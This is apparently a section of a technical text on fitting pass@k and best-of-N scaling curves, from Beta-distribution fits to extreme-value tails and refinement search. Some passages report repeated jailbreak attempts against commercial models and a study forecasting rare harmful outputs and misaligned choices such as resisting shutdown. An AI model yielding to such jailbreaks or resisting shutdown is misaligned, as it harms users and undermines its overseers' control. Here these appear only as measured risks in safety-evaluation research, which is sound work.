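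### Problems with no chance of success

Some problems may have p = 0. If they make up a share $\pi_0$ of the benchmark, pass@k approaches $1-\pi_0$ and stops there, and the fitted formula needs that ceiling as a factor:

$$\text{pass@}k = (1-\pi_0)\left[1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)}\right]$$

In the logs that Brown and colleagues collected, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 127 of 128 school-level word problems within 10,000 attempts. The answer key was wrong for the remaining problem, so no number of attempts would have helped.

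A ceiling on pass@k is easy to miss with few attempts per problem. If a tenth of the problems in the Beta(0.5, 4.5) benchmark are impossible, pass@k is 41% at ten attempts and 72% at a hundred. A plain power law through those two points predicts 94% at ten thousand attempts, but the true value is 88%. The error shows up with more attempts, because the line on the log-log plot flattens as the impossible problems become most of the unsolved ones.

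No amount of data can distinguish p = 0 from a very small p. A problem with p = 0.03%, for example, would still produce ten thousand straight failures about 5% of the time. The fitted ceiling therefore applies only to the budget that produced the log, and the score may exceed it with a larger budget.

### The exponentiated power law

Brown and colleagues fitted their formula in 2024, before anyone had worked out this explanation. They used five sets of problems.

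| Task | Type of problem | Problems | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 128 | 10,000 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 128 | 10,000 |
| MiniF2F-MATH | Formal proofs in the Lean proof language | 130 | 10,000 |
| CodeContests | Programming contests | 140 | 10,000 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Real bug reports from GitHub | 300 | 250 |

The gains were large, especially for weak models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the bug reports with one attempt and 56% with 250.

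The formula came from elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 had described the logarithm of a model's pass rate on coding problems as a power law in training compute, and Brown and colleagues tried the same function with the number of attempts in place of training compute. They write it as $\exp(ak^b)$, with both constants negative. To avoid a clash with the Beta distribution's parameters, it is easier to use positive constants c and d:

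$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(-c\,k^{-d})$$

To fit the curve, they took 40 attempt counts spaced evenly on a log scale up to 10,000, removed duplicates, and estimated its constants with a standard least-squares routine.

The difficulty argument explains why the formula works. When pass@k is close to 1, −ln(pass@k) is almost equal to the unsolved share, so the formula turns into the power law derived above, with d in place of a. The formula also fits well at small k, because taking the logarithm happens to straighten the early part of the curve. In the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example, the unsolved share has a log-log slope of only 0.22 between one and ten attempts, well below its final 0.5. The slope of −ln(pass@k) is 0.46 over the same range and then stays between 0.51 and 0.54.

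Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on these logs. The logs covered the Pythia models, an open family of increasing sizes, on the 128 MATH problems, and repeated attempts to jailbreak several commercial models (trick them into answering a harmful request). On each problem or prompt, −ln(pass@k) fell exponentially, as expected, but its average over problems followed a power law.

The fitted exponent d rose with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.37 for the largest. That makes a big difference to cost: halving −ln(pass@k) takes about 36 times as many attempts with the smallest model and 6.5 times as many with the largest. (Brown and colleagues had noticed that curves within one family tend to share a shape.)

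For Pythia-160M, the fitted constants c = 6.591 and d = 0.280 give 0.14% at one attempt and 61% at ten thousand. Brown and colleagues measured 0.27% and 57%. The formula gets the size of the rise about right over four orders of magnitude, but its prediction is about half the measured value at one attempt and four points too high at ten thousand.

The power law fails more clearly in other cases, including the formal proofs already mentioned. Brown and colleagues don't explain that failure, but they limited proofs to 200 tokens, so any theorem that needs a longer proof had p = 0, which would bend the curve. In the jailbreak data, every prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B within the budget, and −ln(pass@k) fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of prompt difficulty for this model, which had no concentration of near-impossible prompts.

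It is unclear why so many benchmarks have the distribution of hard problems that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues guess that people who build benchmarks aim for a spread of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a curve when it forms a neat pattern. If either guess is right, the power law partly reflects how people choose test problems, and a set of real tasks might not follow it.

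### A rival explanation for the same curve

Levi (2025) derives the Beta formula differently in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*. Levi imagines a model that has memorised a set of answers and sometimes fails to retrieve them. Answers it has not memorised are always wrong, which gives the ceiling. For memorised answers, the chance of a failed retrieval follows a Beta distribution. This section's Beta distribution describes the chance of success instead, so the two parameters swap places and Levi's β is the exponent a.

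Fits to the 2024 MATH curves of Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-2.8B gave exponents between 0.32 and 0.38 and ceilings from 93% to 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues got an exponent of 0.336 for Pythia-2.8B with the exponentiated power law, so the two formulas broadly agree on the exponent.

Levi also tried a different model, in which all problems are equally hard but successive attempts resemble each other more and more, so that k attempts are worth fewer than k independent ones. With the right rate of decay, this model also matches the three curves closely, apart from the first few attempts. Its ceilings are lower, at 80% to 95%. A benchmark average isn't enough to distinguish the two models, which predict different scores at larger budgets.

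Per-problem data can separate the effect of varied difficulty across problems from that of correlated attempts. The exponential curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found on single problems are what independent attempts produce. Bay and Yearick checked independence more directly with logs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, with 256 attempts each in five separate sessions. If attempts within a session were correlated, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions by more than chance allows. The extra correlation was 0.0007, which is practically zero. Varied difficulty is the better explanation, at least for plain repeated sampling from one model with fixed settings.

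The same researchers measured how much problems vary in difficulty using the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly chosen problem. This correlation is 0 if all problems are equally hard and 1 if every problem is either always solved or never solved. For a Beta distribution it equals 1/(a+b+1). On the 2024 logs it was between 0.41 and 0.61 for the two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH.

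A Beta distribution fitted from only this correlation and the average success rate can predict pass@k poorly at large k, because both inputs depend mostly on problems of ordinary difficulty, while the prediction depends on the rare hard ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the correlation is 0.48 and the average success rate is 27%, which gives a = 0.29, b = 0.79 and a predicted pass@10,000 of about 94%. The measured value is 98%. Across the correlation's 95% confidence interval, 0.41 to 0.55, the prediction ranges from 97% down to 90%.

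### From a log to pass@k

Every fit starts from a count for each problem: n attempts, of which s succeeded. The obvious estimate of pass@k puts the observed success rate into the formula, $1-(1-s/n)^k$. This is the with-replacement formula again, and it is too low on average. The 2021 paper that introduced the HumanEval coding benchmark gives an unbiased replacement, which Brown and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both use:

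$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The exact expected-best formula gives an estimate of pass@k when a pass is scored as 1 and a failure as 0. With one success in ten attempts, half of the possible sets of five attempts contain the success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The naive formula, 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5, gives 41%.

The formula works only up to k = n, and larger k requires extrapolation. How far one must extrapolate depends on the number of problems as well as the number of attempts. With 128 problems from the Beta(0.5, 4.5) distribution, about 26 would still be unsolved after a hundred attempts each, and fewer than three after ten thousand. The right-hand end of the curve, which shows the exponent most cleanly, would then depend on two or three problems, and a different random draw of 128 problems could easily move it by more than a percentage point.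 In this case, adding problems helps more than adding attempts, and error bars should come from resampling whole problems, as Bay and Yearick do.

### Why a straight line goes wrong

The common way to extrapolate is to compute pass@k for every k up to n, take logarithms, fit a straight line and extend it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons this works poorly when there are few attempts per problem.

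1. The points are not independent. They all come from the same attempts, and for a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k fixes the estimates at every other k. A hundred points on the line may contain very little information.
2. The points are not equally reliable. For one problem with p = 1% and a hundred attempts, the estimate of pass@1 has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the estimate of pass@100 has one of 48 points. Ordinary regression gives them equal weight.
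3. Some benchmarks don't follow a power law.
4. The power law holds only for large k. The unsolved share can contain a large term that dies away quickly and a small one that dies away slowly, and a short log shows mostly the first.

The fourth problem occurs even with perfect data. A line of the exponentiated form drawn through the exact values of the Beta(0.5, 4.5) example at one and ten attempts predicts that 3.2% of tasks will be unsolved after ten thousand attempts. The true figure is 2.1%.

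Kazdan and colleagues also report that the regression often predicted pass rates above 100%. The line they write down is for log pass@k itself against log k, and such a line can cross 100%. In the same example, it would go through 10% and 45% and reach 206% after a hundred attempts. The exponentiated power law can't exceed 100% for any positive constants, so it avoids this problem, though not the others.

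### Fitting the difficulties instead

The alternative is to fit the distribution of p and calculate the curve from it. A problem with p below 1/n usually has no successes in n attempts, so we can't measure its p, but we can still count such problems. Schaeffer and colleagues, who were the first to use this method, grouped the success rates into bins, with the unmeasurable problems in the lowest ones, and chose the distribution that best matched the counts. On synthetic data with a known exponent, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line fit. The straight-line fit took 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to be equally accurate.

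Kazdan and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found a flaw in the binning: it puts too much weight on the hardest problems, so predictions of pass@k at large k come out too low. They drop the bins and work with the raw counts. If p follows Beta(a, b), the probability of s successes in n attempts is

$$\Pr(s \mid n) = \binom{n}{s}\,\frac{\mathrm{B}(s+a,\ n-s+b)}{\mathrm{B}(a,b)}$$

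where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x+y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. The fit multiplies these probabilities over all problems and picks the a and b that make the product largest. Those values then go into the product formula for pass@k. A problem with no successes needs no special treatment, because the formula already gives the probability of that outcome averaged over every possible p.

Since n can differ between problems, the method also allows adaptive sampling, which always gives the next attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. Distinguishing p = 25% from p = 75% barely helps predict pass@1000, because the model will solve both problems long before the 1000th attempt. Adaptive sampling stops attempting such problems after a few successes.

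The clearest reported errors are for predicting pass@1000 in a simulation with 64 problems, p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in total. The table gives the mean squared error, with its square root in percentage points.

| Estimator | Same number of attempts for each problem | Adaptive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Binned fit | 0.0302 (17 points) | 0.0026 (5 points) |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.000017 (0.4 points) | 0.000006 (0.2 points) |

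This test is favorable to the method because an even spread of p is a Beta distribution, Beta(1, 1), and the true answer is 99.9%. An estimator that assumes the right family of curves should do well.

Kazdan and colleagues also ran a harder test on real data, using logs of 10,000 attempts per problem on programming contests, MATH and jailbreak prompts. They fitted each method to a small part of the logs and compared its predictions with the rest. The beta-binomial fit with adaptive sampling came closest to the measured curves across models and datasets. For some models its mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the other methods, so its typical error was more than three times smaller. The binned fit's predictions were too low at large k.

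The researchers say they could not easily isolate how much adaptive sampling contributed to the improvement on the real data. In simulations, it helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones. It hardly helped when most problems were hard, because there were few easy problems to take attempts away from. It also helped when half the problems had p = 30% and the other half were impossible. With equal sampling, the fit could not separate impossible problems from hard ones and overestimated pass@1000, while adaptive sampling converged quickly on the correct value of 50%.

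The two groups disagree about whether the distribution needs a third parameter for the largest p that any problem can have. Schaeffer and colleagues needed it because in many of their datasets no problem had a success rate above 1% or 10%. Kazdan and colleagues worked out how to fit it properly and found that it did not improve predictions. They also tried a different third parameter, the share of problems with p = 0, which sets a ceiling on the score.

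All of these fits assume a Beta distribution, which may be the wrong shape. Kazdan and colleagues prove that with unlimited attempts their estimate converges on the best-fitting Beta distribution, but they note that the pass@k it predicts may still differ from the true value. The proof also assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't cover methods that learn from earlier failures.

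Their logs of 10,000 attempts are also too small to measure success rates below about one in ten thousand, so nobody has checked the method on the rarer events that matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Such a company could draw far more samples, and Kazdan and colleagues suggest that the simple power-law fit might then be good enough.

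## Fitting curves for continuous scores under repeated sampling

When the scorer returns a number instead of a pass or a fail, V(N) for a problem depends on the distribution of scores rather than on a single success probability. For large N, only the upper end of that distribution matters.

Let F(x) be the probability that one attempt scores x or less. The probability that N independent attempts all score x or less is $F(x)^N$. If x is the 80th percentile, that probability is $0.8^N$, which is 11% for ten attempts and about one in five billion for a hundred. The best of a hundred attempts almost always comes from the top fifth of the distribution, so the shape of the lower four-fifths barely affects it.

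About 38% of attempts at the broadcast-planning task crash, so 1,000 attempts give about 620 valid scores. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the crashes lower the expected best score from 3.24 to about 3.10 standard deviations above the mean valid score.

As a rule of thumb, we can estimate the growth of V(N) from the upper tail of the score distribution. The best of N attempts scores near the level that a single attempt exceeds with probability 1/N, because on average one of the N attempts lands above that level.

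### Three kinds of tail

The distribution of the best of N scores changes as N grows, so statisticians shift and rescale the best score to find a limiting shape. The central limit theorem does the same for averages, where the limit is the normal distribution. For maxima, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem applies. If some shift and scale make the distribution of the best score settle into a fixed shape as N grows, that shape is a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution.

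Scores with normal-like tails belong to the Gumbel family. The chance that a normal score lies more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like $e^{-z^2/2}$. Setting this equal to 1/N gives $z = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the best score in N attempts grows like mean + s·√(2 ln N), where s is the standard deviation. The exponential distribution is also in this family, but its tail is thicker, so the best score grows like ln N and every tenfold increase in attempts adds the same amount.

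With a heavy (Fréchet) tail, the chance that an attempt scores above x falls only as a power of x, $(c/x)^a$, where c is a constant. Setting this chance equal to 1/N gives a best score of roughly $cN^{1/a}$ after N attempts. With a = 3, a thousand times as many attempts yield a best score ten times as high. A heavy tail requires a score with no upper limit, such as a speed-up over a baseline program.

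In the Weibull case, scores have an upper bound M, and the chance that an attempt scores within d of M is $(d/c)^a$ for small d. The best of N attempts then falls short of M by about $cN^{-1/a}$.

The derivative of V(N) with respect to N is the gain per call. The constants missing from the rule of thumb come from the gamma function Γ.

| Tail | V(N) for large N | Gain per call | Fall in the gain from N = 100 to 1,000 |
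|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | mean + s·√(2 ln N) | s / (N·√(2 ln N)) | 12-fold |
| Heavy | Γ(1 − 1/a)·c·N^(1/a) | V(N) / (aN) | 4.6-fold if a = 3 |
| Bounded | M − Γ(1 + 1/a)·c·N^(−1/a) | (M − V(N)) / (aN) | 32-fold if a = 2 |

The heavy-tail formula needs a above 1, because otherwise the expected best score is infinite.

Some scores fit none of the three families. For example, if a program's score is the number of tests it passes, and a fixed share p of attempts pass them all, the gap between the best score and a perfect score shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as it does for a single pass-or-fail problem.

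The bounded law has a clean example in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the language model with a linear regression that draws answers from a normal distribution. The score is minus the squared distance from the right answer, so its maximum is zero. An answer lands within a small distance of the target with probability proportional to that distance, which makes a = 1/2 for the squared error. The expected error of the best of k answers is then

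$$\frac{\pi s^2}{k^2}\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{s^2}\right)$$

where s is the spread of the answers and Δ is the distance from their centre to the target. Doubling the attempts cuts the error to a quarter. A model whose answers centre two standard deviations from the target needs about 7.4 times as many attempts as a well-centred one to reach the same error. If answers become rarer close to the target, the error falls more slowly, as $k^{-2/(1+\beta)}$, where β measures how fast they thin out.

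Halder and Pehlevan also tested language models on grade-school mathematics with a strong scorer. The share of wrong answers fell as a power law with an exponent other than 2. This result is weak evidence for the bounded law, because averaging over questions of varied difficulty also gives a power law.

### The normal case in numbers

Numerical integration gives the exact expected best of N normal draws, in standard deviations above the mean. The table compares it with √(2 ln N) and with a corrected formula.

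| N | Exact expected best | √(2 ln N) | Overstatement | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% | 3.87 |

The shortcut is too high because it drops a slowly changing factor from the normal tail. With L = √(2 ln N), the corrected formula is

$$E(N) \approx L - \frac{\ln\ln N + 1.38}{2L}$$

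The formula for the average best score combines an expression for the most likely best score with the small gap between that value and the average. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) takes the expression for the most likely value from earlier statistical work.

Suppose scores on the van task are normally distributed with a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 5. The expected best of 100 attempts is 78.5, but the shortcut formula, mean + s√(2 ln N), gives 81.2, which takes about 500 attempts to reach on average. The formula works better as a fitted curve. If we treat the mean and s as free constants and choose them to match the exact values at N = 10 and N = 100, the curve is only 0.03 standard deviations too high at N = 10,000. The fitted constants then no longer equal the mean and standard deviation of the scores.

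The formula s/(N·√(2 ln N)) approximates the gain per call to within 10% at every N in the table. At N = 1,000, it gives 0.00027 standard deviations per call, or about 0.001 points on the van task.

A single run gives little information about how the best score grows with the number of attempts N. If individual scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of N has a standard deviation of about 1.28s/√(2 ln N), or 0.35s at N = 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts raises the expected best score by 0.61s, less than twice that spread.

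### Why a normal curve through all the scores misleads

Many score distributions have more than one hump. Faria and Smith studied the scores that three reward models (neural networks trained to grade answers) gave to repeated answers to the same prompt, and consistently found two overlapping humps, each close to normal, with different centres and widths. When the number of attempts N is large, the wider hump determines the best score. If it contains a share w of the answers, N attempts give about the same best score as wN attempts from that hump alone.

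Suppose 90% of programs for the van use a safe strategy and score 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The other 10% use a riskier strategy with the same average and a standard deviation of 10. A normal curve fitted to all the scores has a standard deviation of 4.9 and predicts a best score of 76 after 1,000 attempts and 79 after 10,000. The true expected best scores are about 85 and 92, because the best programs nearly all come from the risky strategy.

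### Extrapolating from the top tenth

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, fit only the upper tail of the scores. They assume that scores above some high percentile follow a normal curve, and they assume almost nothing about the rest. Their algorithm has five steps, shown here on an invented log from the van task.

1. Draw a small number of scores, m. Here m = 60.
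2. Choose a tail fraction α and keep the top α/2 of the scores. Li and colleagues use α = 0.2, so they assume a normal shape for the top 20% and fit the top 10%. The margin protects the fit from irregularities at the edge of the tail. The six highest scores here are 74, 74, 75, 76, 77 and 80.
3. Compute their mean and standard deviation, which are 76 and 2.08.
4. Work back to the full normal curve. The top tenth of a standard normal distribution has a mean of 1.755 and a standard deviation of 0.411. So s = 2.08/0.411 = 5.06, and the curve's centre is 76 − 1.755 × 5.06 = 67.1. This centre need not be close to the average of all 60 scores.
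5. Add s times the exact expected best of N standard normal draws. For N = 1,000, the prediction is 67.1 + 3.24 × 5.06 = 83.5.

The prediction depends heavily on one or two scores. It would have been 80.0 if the best of the 60 programs had scored 77 instead of 80, and 87.7 if that program had scored 83.

Li and colleagues prove that, if the tail really is normal, the error is at most a constant times √(ln N/m), plus a term that vanishes quickly as N grows. Going from a thousand attempts to a million raises √(ln N) by only 41%. The practical problem is that halving the error takes four times as many samples. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, but we can estimate the error for an exactly normal tail. With 60 samples, the predicted best of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.75 standard deviations, as much as the expected gain from raising N from 100 to 1,000. A normal curve fitted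 to all 60 scores would have a standard error of only 0.32 if the whole distribution were normal, so fitting only the tail avoids a possible bias but adds a good deal of noise.

The method also closes only part of the gap in the two-strategy example. Even with unlimited data, fitting the top tenth predicts a best score of 82 after 1,000 attempts and 87 after 10,000, but the true values are 85 and 92. The predictions are too low because some programs in the top tenth still come from the safe strategy.

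### How well the method has done

The evidence for normal tails in real scores comes from 11 distributions, all for one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, continuing partial answers to problems from the AIME 2024 contest. One family of reward models scored the answers. For two of the distributions, Li and colleagues drew 5,000 scores and plotted their percentiles against those of a fitted normal curve, where a perfect match has an R² of 1. Fitting the top 20% of scores raised R² from 0.985 to 0.996 for one and from 0.971 to 0.999 for the other. They compared the other nine with normal curves by eye.

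An R² of this kind is always high, because the two sets of percentiles increase together. An exponential tail would reach about 0.97 on the same plot, so the measured values slightly favour a normal tail over an exponential one. They describe the tail only as far out as one attempt in 5,000.

The paper tests whether its predictions are useful for search, but it does not compare predicted and measured values of V(N), which would be the direct test. The search algorithm writes several openings of 100 tokens each, samples complete answers from each, predicts the best score each could reach, and spends the rest of the budget on the most promising opening. With a budget of 1,000 answers per problem, it tried eight openings with 65 answers each. The highest rewards, summed over the 30 contest problems, came to 120.2, compared with 92.9 for plain best-of-N.

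At 500 answers per problem, choosing the opening with the highest average score reached 61.5, while choosing by predicted best reached 91.2. The tail fits are therefore useful for ranking openings, which is easier than predicting the best score itself. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over best-of-N was smaller, 256.0 against 247.1. The paper also gives 337.9 for what appears to be the same best-of-N run, so the comparison for that model is uncertain.

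All these totals are rewards assigned by a model, not counts of correct answers.

### When the tail is not normal

The table shows what the algorithm would predict for three other distributions with so many pilot samples that sampling noise disappears.

| Scores | Best of 1,000: predicted | Best of 1,000: true | Best of 10,000: predicted | Best of 10,000: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 105.4 | 99.9 | 109.7 | 99.99 |
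| Exponential with mean 1 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Heavy tail with a = 3 and minimum 1 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 29.2 |

For the bounded score, the prediction exceeds the highest possible value, so the mistake is easy to notice. Someone with only the pilot samples would see nothing wrong in the other two rows. The error also grows with N. For the heavy tail, the prediction is 26% too low at 1,000 attempts and 56% too low at 10,000. The theorem does not apply here because its assumption is false.

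### Forecasting rare failures from the highest scores

Safety testers face a version of this problem. A test might use a thousand queries, while a deployed model answers billions, and the worst of those may get a response that no test query did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used tail fitting to predict the worst case from a small test.

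*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* scores each query by its elicitation probability, p, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The highest p among n queries is the best of n draws. Because p can't exceed 1, the paper converts it to ψ = −ln(−ln p), which has no upper limit. It assumes the tail of ψ belongs to the Gumbel family, so the logarithm of the share of queries above a given ψ falls nearly linearly as ψ rises. It fits a line to the ten highest values of ψ in the test and extends it to the level that one query in n would exceed.

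Converted back, the forecast has the form

$$p_{\max}(n) \approx \exp(-c\,n^{-d})$$

with positive constants c and d. This is the exponentiated power law that fits pass@k, with queries in place of attempts. The argument for assuming a Gumbel tail is partly an analogy with training: drawing more queries and keeping the worst resembles taking more optimisation steps, and log loss follows a power law in training compute.

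The tests used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. In the misuse experiments, another model wrote queries that sought harmful information on 19 subjects, and four models supplied the elicitation probabilities. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts must have been off by several orders of magnitude on average. A normal curve fitted to all the ψ values had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, while the tail fit did so in 34%.

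Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the tail fit's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the normal curve's by only 0.08. On a related task, forecasting how often a query's probability would cross a set threshold, the normal curve's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test grew, while the tail fit's stayed at about 0.8. The extra samples made the normal curve more precise in the middle of the distribution but did not correct its tail.

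The forecasts were more accurate when the probabilities were larger. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling each query repeatedly, then forecast the maximum among up to 10,000 queries. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest. For multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, their forecast of the maximum was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the normal curve. When they averaged over groups of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

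Jones and colleagues give no error bars for their forecasts, and they assume that deployed users send the same kinds of queries as the test contains. Because the line is fitted to ten points, it is also sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. As a next step, they suggest testing all three limiting families instead of assuming the Gumbel one.

### Telling the tails apart

The first thing to consider is how the score is defined. A packing percentage cannot exceed 100, so its tail must eventually be bounded. This limit matters more the closer the best scores come to it. In the invented log above, 100% lies 6.5 standard deviations above the curve's centre, and the normal law predicts a best score of only about 92% after a million attempts. But the true ceiling may be much lower, because oddly shaped parcels may never fill more than 85% of the van, and that figure may not be known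 in advance.

The gains from successive tenfold increases in N also help identify the tail, and they can be computed from a single log with the exact expected-best formula. With a normal tail, the gains from 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 attempts are 0.97, 0.73 and 0.61 standard deviations, so each is about 0.8 times the one before. With an exponential tail, the gains soon become equal. Each gain is about 2.2 times the previous one for a heavy tail with a = 3, and about 0.3 times for a bounded score with a = 2. However, a bounded score with a = 10 gives a ratio of 0.79, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the normal case over this range.

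A more formal method fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ is 1/a for a heavy tail, 0 for the Gumbel family and −1/a for a bounded score. With k scores above the threshold, the standard error of the estimated ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so k must be roughly 4a² to separate a heavy tail from ξ = 0 by two standard errors.

| Heavy-tail exponent a | Scores needed above the threshold | Total scores if the threshold is the 90th percentile |
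|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 160 |
| 3 | 36 | 360 |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 |

Separating a normal tail from a bounded one is harder. A normal distribution reaches ξ = 0 only in the limit. Its local value of ξ is −0.27 at the 90th percentile, the same as for a bounded score with a of about 4, and −0.13 at the 99th. A fit to a few hundred normal scores can therefore show a ceiling that does not exist, often not far above the best score so far. A researcher would need about 200 scores above the 99th percentile, and so about 20,000 in total, to tell a normal tail from a bounded one with a = 4.

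Few logs contain enough scores to estimate the shape of the upper tail. The pilot samples in the search experiments of Li and colleagues ranged from 20 to 65 scores per opening, which leaves two to seven in the top tenth. That is enough to estimate the tail's width if its shape is already known, but not to estimate the shape itself. The shape has to come from a larger log of the same model on a similar task. Ideally, that log has enough scores that one can hide most of them, fit a curve to the rest, and compare the predicted best score with the best in the log.

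## Fitting curves for refinement and evolutionary search

The formulas for repeated sampling assume that every attempt's score comes from the same distribution. Under refinement, the distribution depends on the program the model is editing, so there is no single success probability or upper tail to fit.

The gain per call still splits into two parts that a log can measure:

$$\text{gain per call} = \Pr(\text{improvement}) \times E[\text{size} \mid \text{improvement}]$$

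A run improves at a call if that call raises its best score so far. If 6 of 40 runs improve at call 30, by 1.5 points on average, the average gain at that call over all 40 runs is 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.225 points.

Repeated sampling gives a baseline for the chance of an improvement. If t attempts are independent and have no ties, each is equally likely to be the best, so the last one sets a new record with probability 1/t, whatever the distribution of scores. That is 10% at the tenth attempt and 1% at the hundredth. A run of 200 independent attempts sets about six records, counting the first attempt. If a refinement run improves 16 times in 200 calls, its later calls are benefiting from the earlier ones.

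### One model, three curve shapes

A simple model, which is an illustration and not an established law, shows how the chance and size of improvements shape the curve. Let h be the headroom, the distance between the running best and the highest attainable score, and suppose that each improvement removes a fixed fraction c of h. The shape of the curve then depends on how q, the chance of an improvement, changes as h shrinks.

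If q stays constant, each call multiplies the expected headroom by 1 − qc, so the headroom decays exponentially:

$$E[h_t] = h_0(1-qc)^t \approx h_0\,e^{-qct}$$

A good program is usually harder to improve than a poor one, so q may fall with the headroom, as $q = q_0(h/h_0)^m$ for some positive m. If we treat the search as a smooth flow, then $dh/dt = -c\,q_0\,h\,(h/h_0)^m$, and the solution is

$$h(t) = h_0\,(1 + m\,c\,q_0\,t)^{-1/m}$$

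For large t the headroom falls like $t^{-1/m}$. The smooth solution ignores the jumps, so it slightly overstates the headroom, by about 5% in the long run when m = 1 and c = 0.1.

If q drops to zero, the headroom stops shrinking and the curve reaches a plateau.

The table applies this to a van search that starts at 60% with a ceiling of 85%. The initial chance of an improvement is 20%, and each improvement closes a tenth of the gap to the ceiling. In the last column, the chance drops to zero after call 50.

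| Calls | Constant chance | Chance proportional to h | Chance proportional to h² | Chance drops to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 50 | 75.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 75.9 |
| 100 | 81.7 | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 |
| 200 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 75.9 |
| 1,000 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 75.9 |

If the chance is constant, the headroom halves every 34 calls. In the long run, ten times as many calls cut the headroom to a tenth when m = 1 and to about a third when m = 2. Plotting the logarithm of the headroom against the number of calls gives a straight line only when the chance is constant.

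Repeated sampling of a bounded score is a special case of the model. If the chance of landing within h of the maximum is proportional to $h^a$, then m = a, and each improvement removes 1/(a+1) of the headroom on average. This again gives the $N^{-1/a}$ law for bounded tails. Refinement changes the exponent only if editing a good program makes m smaller than a, so that improvements become rare more slowly than with fresh attempts.

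### Why the running best is not enough

The headroom model assumes that the chance of an improvement depends only on the best score so far. Ellis and Castro (2026) prove in *Don't gamble, GAMBLe* that this assumption is false for most systems of this kind. GAMBLe is their framework for analysing a search in terms of its model, scorer, search method and budget.

Two van searches can both reach a best score of 74%, one through a series of small edits and the other through one big jump. Most search methods show the model several earlier programs as well as the best one, so the two prompts differ and the model writes different programs. If this changes the chance of writing a high-scoring program, the two runs have different chances of improving. The best score so far is therefore not a Markov process, meaning a process whose future depends on its past only through its current value.

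The full history of a run and the search method's internal settings together contain everything relevant, but the history grows with every call. Ellis and Castro argue that standard convergence guarantees therefore don't carry over. Guarantees for gradient methods assume a fixed objective, and those for classical evolutionary algorithms assume that mutation works the same way throughout. A search may still converge, but no existing theorem gives the rate, so only the data support a fitted formula. The headroom model's assumption would hold if the prompt depended only on the current best score.

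Ellis and Castro also ran more than 760 searches, most of them 60 iterations long, on three hard optimisation problems. They used 12 models or combinations of models and three search methods, which were AdaEvolve, EvoX and a greedy method they call Best-of-N. Despite its name, Best-of-N is a form of refinement, because the model edits the highest-scoring program and is also shown several others.

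One problem was to pack polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, into the smallest possible rectangle. Final scores often clustered, and when the clusters were around 44 and 72, the mean of 58 matched no actual run. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B ended near 44 with all three search methods. Since eb1, a closed system that combines several models, reached 82, the score of 44 was a limit on what GPT-OSS-20B could find.

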